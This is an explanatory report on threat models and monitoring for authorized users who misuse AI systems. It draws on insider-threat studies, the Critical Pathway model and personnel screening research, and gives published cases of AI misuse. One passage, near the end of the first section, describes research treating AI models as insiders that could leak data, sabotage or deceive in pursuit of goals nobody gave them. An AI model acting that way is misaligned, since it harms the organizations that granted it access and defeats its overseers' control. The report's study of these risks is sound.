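# Threat models and monitoring for authorized users who misuse AI systems

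## Who authorized users are and how they can misuse an AI system

An authorized user of an AI system is anyone who has received access to it and uses it, whatever the purpose. Most purposes are ordinary, but some users log in like everyone else and use their accounts to run frauds, break into company networks or write software for weapons.

Security specialists have worked for decades on a related problem called insider threat. An insider is someone with authorized access to an organization's systems, premises or information who could use that access to do harm. Examples include a clerk who copies the customer list, an intelligence officer who sells secrets, and an administrator who wipes the servers before leaving the job. Researchers have learned a fair amount about how such people behave before they do harm, how to limit what each can access, and how hard they are to catch. Users of an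 AI system resemble insiders in some ways but not others, so an AI company can apply only the research that fits the similarities.

### The layers of an AI deployment

A person may reach a large AI model through one company or several. The provider runs the model and issues access to it. A deployer is an organization that offers the provider's model to its own staff or customers, such as a hospital that gives its doctors an assistant or an airline with a chatbot on its website. The end user is the person typing. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot at home deals directly with the provider, without a deployer. Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, distinguishes the same three parties in the constitution it wrote for them in 2026, where it calls deployers "operators".

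The EU's AI Act defines these roles a little differently. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A start-up selling a chatbot built on someone else's model would probably be a provider too. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. That exception leaves out private subscribers, who matter a good deal here, so the simpler terms are more useful.

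An account is the provider's record of a customer, which includes a name or email address, a payment method, and a set of permissions. People sign in with a password, while programs use an API key, a long secret string sent with each request. API stands for application programming interface, the channel through which programs reach the model. The key identifies only the customer to bill, and anyone who has it can use it.

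A log is the stored record of what passed through an account, typically the prompts, the model's answers and the times. Data retention is how long the provider keeps prompts and answers, and it limits how far back an investigator can look. Some customers use services with zero data retention, which leave no content to review. A safety classifier is a separate automated filter, usually itself a machine-learning model, that scores prompts or answers for dangerous content and can block them. Its input is text and does not normally include information about the user's job, debts or grudges.

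Each party therefore has a partial view. A deployer may know an employee's name and manager but never look at the prompts, while the provider may hold the prompts but not know who typed them. Sometimes users don't even know whose model they are using. Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, silently passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of operations that Anthropic shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Those customers thought they were using Kimi.

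### What a threat model states

A threat model states who might do harm, with what access, skill and motive, to whom, and who could notice. For example, an accountant with average computer skills and a grievance over pay could use an AI assistant connected to the finance folders to find and copy salary records. This would harm the employer and the people in the records. The finance manager or the IT department might notice, but the provider almost certainly would not. This account is more specific than "employees might misuse the chatbot", so people can dispute it and ask whether the assistant needs access to the finance folders.

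The fields about people matter as much as the ones about technology. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out that the likelihood of malicious use depends on the model and on the skills, resources and intentions of the people involved, which are all hard to determine. Their paper, *The PPOu Framework*, separates three questions: whether a system could serve a harmful purpose at all, how well it would serve that purpose, and whether anybody actually uses it that way. Testers can work on the first two before release. Evidence on actual use comes from investigations, and it is skewed because people who misuse a system try to hide it. Anthropic's cases are skewed further because the company chose the most notable and novel ones, which it states are not typical. They are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens, but not of how often it does.

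### Access rather than intent

*The DoD Insider Threat Program* (2024), the instruction that governs the US military's work in this field, defines an insider as "any person who has, or once had, authorized access" to the Department of Defense's information, facilities, networks, people or other resources. This includes a cook with a base pass and a contractor who left five years ago, whatever their motives. An insider threat is a person with such access who breaks law or policy, "wittingly or unwittingly", in a way that does or might do damage. Authorized access means having an active card, pass or similar proof of identity that gets its holder through a gate or onto a network.

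For many years, the UK's technical authority for personnel security defined an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorized purposes. In 2023 it changed to a definition based on access or knowledge. Martin and Mercer (2025), who recount this change in *I'm Sorry Dave*, remark that the new definition makes literally everyone an insider. Their own definition keeps the older idea that an insider is a person who betrays trust.

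For AI systems, the definition based on access seems the better one to borrow. A provider can check from the start whether it has issued someone an account, but it can't check that person's intent then, and often can't later either. If the definition depended on intent, an investigator would have to establish what someone intended before deciding whether the term covered them. The drawback of the access definition is that it includes an enormous number of blameless people and doesn't help identify which users to worry about.

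The categories of authorized user and insider overlap but are not identical. A bank employee who uses the bank's AI assistant is both. A student with a chatbot subscription is an authorized user but hardly an insider of the AI company in the ordinary sense, because the company never interviewed the student and no one there would notice a change in the student's mood. Neumann (1999), in *The Challenges of Insider Misuse*, argued that insider status is relative, so the same person can be an insider in one frame of reference and an outsider in another. The bank employee, for example, is an insider at the bank but an outsider to the company that provides the AI system.

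Neumann also pointed out that insider misuse cannot exist where every user may do everything, because nobody has defined anything as misuse. In an AI deployment, the provider's usage policy defines misuse, and at work the employer's rules do too. A general-purpose model will help with nearly any kind of writing or programming, so these rules have to set limits that physical barriers, such as locked filing cabinets, used to set.

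### Five kinds of authorized user

The people with legitimate access fall into at least five groups, and a threat model for one is a poor guide to the next.

| Kind of user | Access | Likely motive | Skill needed | Who is harmed | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer account holder | General chat and coding tools behind standard filters | Money, a grudge, ideology | Little for fraud; more for hacking or weapons work | Mostly strangers | The provider; family or friends by luck |
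| Employee using an employer's system | The model plus the employer's files and tools | A grievance, money, a rival's offer; often plain carelessness | Low, given knowledge of where things are | The employer, colleagues, customers | Managers, coworkers, the IT department |
| Business building a product on the model | High volume through an API; control of the instructions behind the product | Profit | Ordinary software engineering | Its own customers and outsiders | The provider in part; app stores, payment firms, customers |
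| Vetted professional with extra capabilities | Functions withheld from the public | Ideology, money, pressure from a state or employer | High, and already present | Potentially the public at large | The provider, the home institution, expert colleagues |
| Staff who run the system | Logs, accounts, filter settings, perhaps the model itself | Curiosity, money, a grievance, recruitment by outsiders | Low for reading data, high for hiding it | Users, the provider, the public | Colleagues, and auditors with records the staff cannot edit |

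For consumers, the skill column is the least settled. Anthropic's investigators report that single operators now sustain hacking campaigns against many victims that would have taken a skilled team a year earlier, and that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. A threat model that rules out lone amateurs because they lack skill may already be out of date when people read it. Motives haven't changed in the same way, since people still want money.

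What an employee can reach through an AI system depends mostly on what the employer has connected to it. According to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), GenAI.mil, the US military's in-house AI platform, had over 1.3 million users by mid-2026, and AI agents that personnel build on it may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Those users already know roughly where the interesting material is, which Neumann considered the ordinary insider's main advantage over an intruder, and the assistant can shorten their search. An employee might also use an employer's assistant against someone outside the organization, and the provider may then see only one large corporate customer among many. Official guidance has been slow to address these risks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised its insider threat guide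 in September 2026, but according to Infosecurity Magazine, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive rather than its wider role in insider incidents.

The third group, businesses, can do harm at a scale that individuals seldom manage. One app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026 Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The studio mixed in paid humans, roughly one for every three personas, to handle live video calls. Its instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed that the customer was paying to talk to a machine. Anyone looking for a wicked end user would have found only victims, because the misuser was the deployer.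 (The studio got its access through resellers, so it is not a clean example of an authorized business, but nothing in the scheme required that. A properly registered company could have done the same.)

Trusted access programs give vetted professionals capabilities withheld from the general public. The provider has more reason to trust these users, but also more to lose if it is wrong, since a trained person needs the model more for speed than for instruction. None of the misuse in Anthropic's account involved its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use. This is only mildly reassuring, because fewer users would produce fewer cases anyway, and an expert's misuse is the easiest to pass off as legitimate work.

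Staff are the users most like traditional insiders, and the worst placed to monitor themselves. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a study of what a computer's activity records can reveal, includes staff, and anyone who gains their powers, in a category called the clandestine user. Such a user can work below the level at which the machine records anything, and the firm judged this user quite possibly the hardest to detect. Neumann noted that such people can create invisible accounts and need no accomplice. At an AI company, the equivalent would be an engineer who can read customers' conversations, or switch off a filter for a friend, and then alter the log.

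### Who is harmed, and who has reason to watch

In the classic insider case, the organization that granted the access is also the victim. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines insider threat as the potential for an insider to use access or understanding of an organization "to harm that organization". The cases studied in Shaw and Sellers's *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* fit this definition. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen betrayed the agencies that employed them, and Aaron Alexis attacked the Washington Navy Yard, to which he had access. An employer in that position has a strong reason to pay for monitoring. The Defense Department requires each of its components to run a hub that combines personnel records, police information, network monitoring and other information, and any disaster a hub prevents would have harmed the department itself.

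When someone misuses a chatbot subscription, the person harmed has often never dealt with the provider. The 25,000 people on the dating apps had paid Anthropic nothing and had no contract with it, while the provider earns money from the account doing the damage. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, and they usually expect the parties to the transaction to take too little care to prevent it. Providers do have reasons to watch for misuse: their reputation, the threat of lawsuits and regulation, and their employees' consciences. But these reasons are weaker and less regular than a bank's reasons for watching its own vault.

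Copying is the main form of misuse in which the provider is itself the victim, so the provider has a commercial interest in catching the misuser. Rivals sometimes collect a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model, a practice the industry calls distillation. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to one such campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba.

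The contrast is one of proportion, since the older literature also includes outside victims. Neumann's examples from the 1990s include authorized users who abused tax, police and vehicle-registration databases, where the people most exposed were presumably those in the records. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) includes harm to an organization's customers and employees in its scope of insider threat. The European Commission's *Recital 13* states that the use of an AI system may affect people other than the deployer. Employees and staff, the second and fifth kinds in the table, still mostly endanger the organization that gave them access or the people it serves. The difference is greatest for consumers and businesses.

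The type of user also affects who can notice misuse. An office worker about to do serious harm has colleagues who might notice, but a subscriber at home may have nobody who knows about both the account and the plan. Victims see the damage but usually can't identify the tool. Some of the dating-app customers began to suspect that they were talking to a bot (the studio's software tracked which ones), but they had no way to tell whose model it was. The provider can see how its model is used but seldom learns what happened as a result.

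However, a provider has an advantage that few employers have had, because its users type out what they are trying to do. Governments, United Nations panels or outside investigators used to uncover weapons programs by piecing together evidence from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic found several in its own records, including one run by a group in Yemen that came back to Claude within hours of a failed rocket test to work out what had gone wrong. A provider that keeps its logs may therefore have better evidence, despite its weaker incentive.

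### Hard cases

The definition of an authorized user depends on someone having granted access. It works well enough when whoever granted access had the right to do so, granted it to this particular person, and has not revoked it. In several common situations, one of these conditions is not met.

Someone who uses a stolen API key is not an authorized user, but the system treats them as one. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole AI keys from companies they had broken into, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organizations. James P. Anderson Co. called such an intruder a masquerader and observed that a computer treats anyone with the right name and password as a legitimate user. The firm also noted that a masquerader's activity is added to the real owner's, so it tends to show up at odd hours or in odd amounts, while a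 legitimate user who abuses his own access may leave no unusual pattern. That makes the authorized user harder to catch. The distinction also matters for the response, since banning the account punishes the company whose key was stolen.

To the provider, a reseller who shares one account among many customers looks a lot like an honest deployer, since each is a single customer with many people using its account. The reseller, unlike the deployer, lacks the provider's permission to serve others, so its customers are not authorized users, even if each of them paid in good faith. Anthropic found one such account serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. The log of an account shared this way is nearly useless for profiling a user because it mixes many people's activity.

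A banned user who registers again under a false name, as one operator did within days of a ban, is an outsider with a working login, because the provider has withdrawn its consent. The Defense Department would still count a former member of its own workforce as an insider, because its definition includes the words "once had". This makes sense because someone who has used a system for months keeps what they learned, including which requests the filters stop.

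A working scientist who connects from a country the provider does not serve is harder to classify. The scientist does genuine laboratory research but got the account by hiding where the traffic came from. Breaking a regional rule does not by itself show harmful intent, and Anthropic states that it does not assert that the scientists it banned meant any harm. Whether someone is entitled to an account is a separate question from whether they do damage with it, but the two are easy to confuse because many of the misusers in Anthropic's published cases had also evaded its regional rules. There is therefore less evidence about fully entitled users who misused their accounts than the number of published cases suggests.

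The last human case is the user who does harm without meaning to. This person is authorized, and the Defense Department's definition of insider threat covers harm done "unwittingly." CISA separates negligence, where someone knows the rule and ignores it, from accident, such as sending a confidential document to a mistyped address. A less familiar case with AI is a competent person who does a small piece of a job whose purpose others have concealed. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat program, which employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons, most of whom believed that the work was basic or defensive science. A threat model should include such people but list no motive for them. Neumann cautioned that misuse which looks accidental may be deliberate, so an innocent explanation doesn't fully rule out intent.

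Other research treats the AI model itself as the insider. Pistillo and colleagues argue that models now have authorized access to sensitive networks and could leak, sabotage or deceive in pursuit of goals nobody gave them, and that most official definitions do not cover this because they refer to "a person". Martin and Mercer think their own definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Pistillo and colleagues call the risk functionally indistinguishable from the human one, but grant that misbehavior in adversarial tests does not necessarily carry over to real use. Some tools, such as logs and limits on access, apply to both problems. But investigators cannot check a misaligned model for debts, resentments or foreign bank accounts, and suspending a customer does not correct the model. When a person misuses a model, the model may be working exactly as designed, and the harmful purpose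 is the user's.

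## What insider cases show about warning signs

A behavioral precursor is an observable act or change in a person that tends to come before a harmful act. For instance, an employee might start quarreling with coworkers or ask for a colleague's password. If precursors were reliable, an employer or an AI provider could step in before any damage. But nearly everything researchers know about them comes from studying cases in which the damage had already happened, which limits what the findings can support.

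### Forty-nine acts of sabotage

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents of computer sabotage in the United States between 1996 and 2002. The team came from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security program at Carnegie Mellon University. In each incident, a current or former employee or contractor attacked an organization in a critical sector such as telecommunications, banking or government, mainly to damage it or to hurt a particular person.

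The researchers found their cases in news and court databases and in the Secret Service's own files. They worked backward from the harm to when the insider first had the idea, looking for anything the insider had said or done along the way. They read investigative reports and court records, interviewed one of the saboteurs and people at 25 companies and 39 police or prosecutors' offices, and answered several hundred questions about each case. When they couldn't answer a question about a case, they left that case out of the percentage for that question, so the percentages are based on slightly different numbers of cases.

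In 92 percent of the cases, a specific event or series of events triggered the insider's actions. The most common was the end of the person's employment (47 percent), followed by a dispute with a current or former employer (20 percent) and a demotion or transfer (13 percent). Eighty-five percent of the insiders held a grievance beforehand, nearly always about work, and 84 percent acted at least partly out of revenge.

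Eighty percent of the insiders had already caused someone concern through behavior such as lateness, absence, arguments with coworkers and poor work. In 97 percent of those cases somebody at work had noticed, and in 74 percent the insider had faced consequences for the behavior.

Sixty-two percent of the insiders planned the harm in advance, but the planning was noticeable in only 37 percent of cases, usually online. In 31 percent of cases, other people, most often coworkers, knew something about the insider's plans, intentions or activities. One in five insiders made a direct threat of harm. All of them made the threat to people the attack would not affect, and only one also threatened the target.

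The researchers judged which behavior was "noticeable" after they knew the outcome. A script that looks suspicious after a server has failed may have looked like maintenance the week before. Some cases, though, needed little interpretation. One support technician objected to handling modem problems and emailed his employer that he would do the job "with very little effort and no attention to detail". He wrote to a coworker that he might end up pummeling the owner. After he resigned, the owner let him keep his email access as a paying customer. Several weeks later, he used fake accounts he had created to change the administrative passwords and delete the billing system. He had told a relative and a former coworker that he meant to harm the company.

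The makeup of the sample affects how widely the findings apply. Ninety-six percent of the insiders were men, and 86 percent held technical jobs. Fewer than half still had authorized access at the time of the attack, so many were no longer authorized users in the sense that matters for an AI system. The researchers also excluded cases in which the insider mainly wanted money or information, so revenge is prominent partly because of how they selected cases. They found no demographic profile of a saboteur (ages ranged from 17 to 60) and advised employers to watch behavior instead.

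Later writers have sometimes misquoted the study. In their 2015 review of insider cases, Shaw and Sellers apply the 37 and 31 percent figures to the financial sector, where the 31 percent figure is badly wrong. They also state that dismissed employees committed more than 80 percent of sabotage against critical infrastructure systems. In the 2005 study, 59 percent of the insiders were former employees, and employers had fired or laid off a little over half of those, or about a third of all the insiders.

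### How much time the signs allow

A warning sign is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. Claycomb, Huth and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying indicators of insider threats*, built timelines of sabotage cases and measured the time between points such as the start of planning and the moment of damage. In nearly 71 percent of the cases, the insider either took no observable malicious action before the attack or took one less than a day before it. An analyst who read the alerts every morning would have missed most of these cases.

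In insider cases, most of the observable events before an attack were behavioral rather than technical, especially the earlier ones. Quarrels and sulking may give a manager time to act, but they usually aren't followed by an attack. Malicious acts on the network are far more specific signs, but they tend to appear when it is nearly too late. An AI provider sees almost none of the early behavioral signs because it doesn't employ its customers.

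### Fraud looks different

*Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) was an earlier companion study by the Secret Service and CERT. It used the same method of working backward from incidents, and covered 23 incidents in banking and finance that involved 26 insiders. Fifteen of the incidents were fraud, four were theft of intellectual property and four were sabotage.

| | Sabotage, 49 incidents | Banking and finance, 23 incidents |
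|---|---|---|
| Most common motive | Revenge, at least in part (84%) | Financial gain (81%) |
| Earlier behavior had caused concern | 80% | 27%, or 39% of those with data |
| Insider planned in advance | 62% | 81% |
| Planning was noticeable | 37% | 31% |
| Someone else knew something | 31% | 85% |

The two teams treated missing information differently. The banking study's main percentages count an unknown as a "no", while the sabotage study drops it, so the fair comparison for concerning behavior is 80 percent against 39. That is still a large gap, although the 39 percent stands for only seven people out of 18. (The banking study also has a figure for disgruntlement, but the main text gives 19 percent of 26 insiders and a footnote gives nine people, and these can't both be right.)

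Someone else knew in 85 percent of the cases, but those people were mostly accomplices or others who stood to gain, so they had little reason to raise the alarm. Coworkers knew in only 22 percent of the cases.

Few of these insiders struck their managers or colleagues as difficult. One was a top salesman who committed credit card fraud after ten years of outstanding service. Another was a currency trader who lost his bank more than $600 million while altered records made him look like one of its best performers. A manager watching for sullen or unreliable employees would have missed both.

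The pattern in banks is probably the better guide to consumers and businesses that misuse their AI accounts, since many of them, like the operators of the dating-app scheme that Anthropic uncovered, want money and have no quarrel with the provider. The sabotage findings more closely fit employees of deployers and providers. Theft of intellectual property may need a separate explanation, and *The prince of insiders* (Whitty, Ruddy and colleagues, 2024) approaches it through multiple pathways.

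### The Critical Pathway to Insider Risk

Shaw and Sellers tried to fit the recurring signs into a sequence they call the critical path, which practitioners now know as the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk. The risk is supposed to grow as its four elements accumulate.

Personal predispositions are what someone brings to the job: a medical or psychiatric condition that affects judgment, trouble getting along with people, a history of breaking rules, or ties to people with hostile or competing interests. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had difficulties with alcohol. They add that only a small minority of people with such predispositions ever do anything harmful.

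Stressors are personal, professional or financial events that put pressure on those weaknesses. Thomas Dolce, a civilian Army employee convicted of espionage, did most of his spying during the three years his wife was dying of cancer, soon after his mother's sudden death.

Concerning behaviors are the visible results, such as policy violations, unreported foreign travel, money trouble or angry messages. Problematic organizational responses come next. The employer may overlook the behavior, investigate it badly, or react so harshly that the person becomes more dangerous. The path ends with the hostile act, usually after some preparation. A person can leave the path at any stage because their life improves or a manager handles the problem well.

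Shaw and Sellers apply the model to several historical cases, including Benedict Arnold, the American general who went over to the British in 1780. His predispositions included frequent fights, arrests for assault and disorderly conduct, smuggling, and many personal and professional ties to British officials. His stressors were deaths in the family, crippling war injuries, lawsuits, career reversals and serious financial trouble. His concerning behavior was obvious. He wrote a petulant letter to Congress, insulted the members of his court martial, received a reprimand from George Washington, turned down a command Washington offered him, and approached the French for a loan. As for the organizational response, Washington apparently didn't know how disaffected Arnold was, and Arnold's suspicious questions about American spies didn't worry him.

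Many officers in the Continental Army must have had debts, wounds, grievances against Congress or old British friends, as Benedict Arnold did, and nearly all of them stayed loyal. Everything in the model's account of Arnold may be true, but his life looks like a path to treason because the reader already knows he committed it. To find out whether these warning signs predict betrayal, researchers would have to study the other officers too.

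The categories are also loose enough to fit very different behavior. Shaw and Sellers assert that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", which is hard to refute if committing such an act counts as evidence of poor adjustment. Their review cites Ana Montes, a US defense analyst who spied for Cuba, as an example of concerning behavior because she alienated colleagues and walked out of an urgent meeting. In a 2022 update, the model's developers cite her as someone who kept quiet and avoided attention. If one person can illustrate both, investigators probably have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a sign.

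The order of the steps is not settled either. Shaw and Sellers write that the factors appear to accumulate in roughly the model's order, citing an unpublished preliminary analysis, but later in the article they list the order as a hypothesis for future research. In the 2022 update, stressors and bad organizational responses can occur anywhere along the path.

Shaw (2024) has since widened the model in response to comments from practitioners. It adds immaturity to the predispositions and new kinds of stressor, including mergers, changes of leadership and events that affect a whole community, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. It seems plausible that these push some people toward harm, but they are weak warning signs because they can apply to so many people, and a pandemic affects everyone. Each new category makes it easier to fit anyone into the model, including people who are not offenders.

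### From "most offenders showed it" to "it predicts offending"

Designing a warning system from the case studies also requires knowing how common the sign is among people who never do anything wrong, which the case studies can't show.

Imagine a company with 10,000 employees, ten of whom will sabotage it. If the 80 percent figure from the 2005 study holds, eight of the ten will have caused concern beforehand. Whether this helps the company find them depends on how many of the other 9,990 have also caused concern. Keeney and colleagues studied only saboteurs, so the numbers in the first column below are invented.

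| Innocent employees who have caused concern | Number of them | Saboteurs who have caused concern | Chance that an employee who has caused concern is a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7,992 | 8 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 1,998 | 8 | 0.4% |
| 5% | about 500 | 8 | 1.6% |
| 1% | about 100 | 8 | 7.4% |

In the top row, the sign is worthless, because an employee who shows it has a 0.1 percent chance of being an offender, the same as an employee picked at random. The table uses a form of Bayes' theorem. The odds that an employee who shows the sign is an offender equal the odds for any employee multiplied by a ratio. That ratio is the share of offenders who show the sign divided by the share of innocent employees who show it, so knowing that 80 percent of offenders show the sign is not enough to judge its value. If 20 percent of innocent employees also show it, the ratio is 80 to 20, or four, and odds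 of 1 to 999 become 4 to 999.

Nobody knows how many people show most of the published signs, but for some signs the number must be large. Lateness, arguments and poor work are common in any office. The developers of the Critical Pathway cite an estimate that about one American in ten has a personality disorder, and they acknowledge that far more people have one than ever attack their employer.

A sign can also be useful even if few offenders show it. In the 2005 study, 27 percent of cases involved technical groundwork, such as testing a logic bomb (a program that does its damage at a set time) or sabotaging the backups. If just one innocent employee in a thousand did anything similar, an employee who did would have roughly a one in five chance of being a saboteur, much higher than for any sign in the table. A security team that ranked its indicators by how many past offenders had shown them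 would put this one near the bottom.

### The offenders nobody caught

The ratio's numerator is also uncertain, because researchers can study only the insiders they know about. Keeney and colleagues warn that their cases may not represent those that never reached a newspaper, a court or the Secret Service, and that organizations are often reluctant to report an attack. Ninety percent of the insiders in their sample faced criminal charges.

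Known insider cases can overstate how common a warning sign is among offenders, because offenders aren't caught at random. Suppose 200 employees commit sabotage, 100 of them openly angry and 100 quiet. Investigators catch 60 of the angry ones, because anger draws suspicion, and 15 of the quiet ones. Researchers who study the 75 known cases will find that 80 percent of saboteurs were openly angry, when the true figure is 50 percent. An employer who relies on this finding will watch angry employees even more closely, and the next set of cases will seem to confirm the pattern.

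The developers of the Critical Pathway acknowledge that they learned only from people who had been investigated and caught, and in most cases prosecuted. They compare this to a known problem in medicine, where a study of hospital patients can give a misleading picture of a disease because it leaves out people who had the disease but never went to a hospital. They also acknowledge that their approach looks for people who stand out, so it can miss someone who moves quietly toward an attack and gives few or no clues.

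They concede less about motive. They accept that some spies and other insiders are not disgruntled, but report that they have rarely found one driven by greed or ideology who hadn't also become disgruntled at work, especially when they looked beyond the obvious factors. This may be a real pattern among people who betray their employers, but an investigator who searches any adult's working life for resentment will usually find some, so the observation also needs a comparison group.

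### Testing the pathway

Shaw and Sellers wrote in 2015 that the ability to predict who will commit a harmful insider act was "not well established". The model's developers have since turned it into a score, which mostly adds up the factors a person shows and gives extra weight to recent stressors. The developers say they don't know whether risk rises linearly as factors add up, jumps at some threshold, or depends on particular combinations of factors.

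In a pilot study, the developers compared the average scores of three groups. The "known good" group averaged 14.8, people referred for investigation averaged 27.0, and "known bad" cases from the archives averaged 51.7. The averages are in the right order, as they would have to be for the score to be useful. But the developers call the results preliminary, and for several reasons they don't show that the score can predict anything.

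The three averages don't show how widely individual scores vary. The developers would get a mean of 14.8 if every innocent employee scored about 15, but also if one in twenty scored 52 and the rest scored about 13. In a company of 10,000, the second possibility would mean that around 500 innocent people score the same as known offenders.

The comparison is also biased in the score's favor. Employees are referred for investigation because they have done something worrying, and worrying behavior earns points, so the middle group was bound to score higher than the first. The archival cases had also been fully investigated. After an arrest, agents interview the family, pull the bank records and go through years of email, and they find drinking, debts and old quarrels that nobody would have looked for in a colleague who had done nothing. Since the score adds up whatever they find, more evidence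 tends to produce a higher score. Whoever scores an archival case may also know how it ended, which could influence the scoring.

Most importantly, a score can predict an act only if it comes before the act. The developers have also scored some individuals repeatedly as they moved toward an insider act and found that their scores rose, which is closer to the evidence prediction requires. But all of those people went on to commit insider acts. Without similar records for employees who went through a bad year and then recovered, we can't know how often a score rises without an insider act following.

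A proper test would score a large workforce, keep the results sealed, and wait to see who commits an insider act. This would take years because such acts are so rare, and it would raise an ethical problem. An employer who sees a worrying score will want to intervene, and if the intervention works, the score will look like a false alarm. An employer who does nothing for the sake of the study may have to justify that decision later. The developers themselves say this kind of validation has yet to be done.

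Shaw mostly describes tools and new hypotheses. One application takes about two hours to score a new case, and a shorter index takes 20 minutes and agrees closely with it. This agreement shows that the two instruments measure the same thing, but not what that thing is. Another program scans employees' messages for unusual levels of anger, blame and victimization. In earlier studies, these levels separated merely unhappy employees from those with signs of insider risk, though having such signs is not the same as committing an insider act. More than 2,000 practitioners have taken training in the model, and the developers disclose that their company earns money from such training. Shaw calls the model a "useful heuristic", which seems about right. Investigators who already have a reason to look at someone can use it as a reminder to ask about debts, pressures and the employer's own conduct,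 but it does not justify ranking a whole workforce by risk.

In *SoK*, a systematic literature review, Saddiqa and Ruohonen (2025) conclude that psychological perspectives on insider threats remain underdeveloped and need stronger theoretical foundations.

### Screening people before they get access

An organization can also look for warning signs before it gives anyone access. Personnel reliability programs, which began in nuclear and chemical weapons work, aim to do this. They may include background investigations, psychological tests, polygraphs, drug tests, credit checks and continued monitoring. After somebody mailed anthrax spores in 2001, infecting 22 people and killing five of them, the FBI's investigation focused on American scientists. The US government later asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) how to make sure that people who handle the most dangerous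 pathogens are reliable.

NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) advised against a national personnel reliability program. The board listed desirable traits, including emotional stability, a good attitude toward safety rules and freedom from vulnerability to coercion, and looked for ways to measure them. Some were exceedingly difficult to measure objectively, and it wasn't clear that they predicted insider threats. The board found little evidence that the usual assessments would do more to identify a dangerous insider than existing background checks already did.

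Psychological tests can detect major mental illness, but the board judged that identifying malevolent intent was extremely difficult, if not impossible. Debts, affairs and foreign contacts might expose someone to blackmail, but they don't show that the person would give in. The board called credit checks "essentially meaningless" for a group that ranges from graduate students to tenured professors. Medical examinations served laboratory safety but had no demonstrated value against insiders.

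Scientists who wanted access already had to pass a government check for serious crimes, terrorist ties, illegal drug use and certain other disqualifications. Fewer than 1 percent of applicants failed, which NSABB took as a sign that institutions were screening out unsuitable people beforehand or that the check was deterring them. Very few scientists may fall into those categories in the first place. We can't infer anything about the people who passed from the low failure rate.

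The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) notes that people accused or convicted in several major American espionage and terrorism cases had passed screening. The screeners did not necessarily make a mistake. Defense Department research on more than 200 Americans convicted of espionage-related offenses since the Second World War indicates that all but one, Ana Montes, joined the government with no intention of betraying it. Their debts, grievances or divided loyalties came later, so even a perfect test on the first day would have cleared nearly all of them.

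NSABB also warned that intrusive checks might deter talented young researchers from the field and isolate those who stayed from other scientists, which could even increase the danger. It preferred engaged leadership, meaning supervisors who know their staff, take security seriously and make it normal to report a worry. Many of the people it consulted considered this the best defense, but their opinion is weaker evidence than a controlled study, and the board held psychological tests to a higher standard. The main argument for engaged leadership is that it imposes little burden and has other benefits.

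AI companies face a similar choice when they vet professionals for trusted access programs. A provider can confirm that applicants work at the laboratory they list and may be able to check for relevant convictions. The research on pathogen laboratories gives providers little reason to add a personality test. They also can't directly adopt NSABB's preferred remedy, because the supervisor who might notice a change in an applicant two years later works for the laboratory rather than the provider.

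## Warning signs in how people use AI systems

An AI provider may have the exact text of its customers' requests, but it has no personnel files on them and no coworkers to ask about them. Some of the precursors described in research on insider threats therefore apply to AI accounts much better than others.

| Precursor | What an employer can see | What a provider can see about a consumer | What an employer can see when staff use its AI system |
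|---|---|---|---|
| Predispositions | Background checks, references, years of acquaintance | Almost nothing | The same as any employer |
| Stressors | Demotions, disputes, some family and money trouble | Whatever the user chooses to type | The same, plus what staff type, if anyone reads it |
| Other people's observations | Reports from coworkers and managers | Nothing, unless a relative or victim writes in | Reports from coworkers and managers |
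| Technical preparation | Activity on its own network, often very late | Requests for code, tools and instructions | Both, if it keeps the logs |
| Stated intent | Remarks that somebody passes on | Whatever the user writes to the model | Both, in principle |

### What survives the move

Providers mostly can't see users' predispositions. A provider doesn't know whether a new subscriber has a history of fights or broken rules, and it couldn't find out without a background check, which few people would accept just to use a chatbot.

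Stressors are somewhat more visible because people confide in chatbots. Mother Jones (2026) reported that the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 had told ChatGPT that women hated him, and that his chat logs show he was lonely and suicidal. An employer might never have learned this. But the provider can't check what users write about their lives, and it won't know that a user is deep in debt if they ask only about spreadsheets.

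Distress is also a poor sign by itself, because so many people experience it. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), written for the FBI, used police files on 63 people who opened fire in public places in the United States between 2000 and 2013. At least a third of them (21) had thought about or attempted suicide in the year before the attack. A national survey found that about 4 percent of American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2015. The difference is large, and few other findings in this literature come with a comparison figure. Still, 4 percent of American adults is roughly ten million people, and almost none of them will shoot anyone.

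Most of the warnings in the FBI study came from other people's observations, which don't normally reach the provider of a consumer account. Somebody had noticed worrying behavior through what the shooter said in 95 percent of the cases, through what the shooter physically did in 86 percent, through writing in 27 percent, and through online behavior in 16 percent. These attacks came before chatbots, and people probably type more now, but a provider still sees only what they type.

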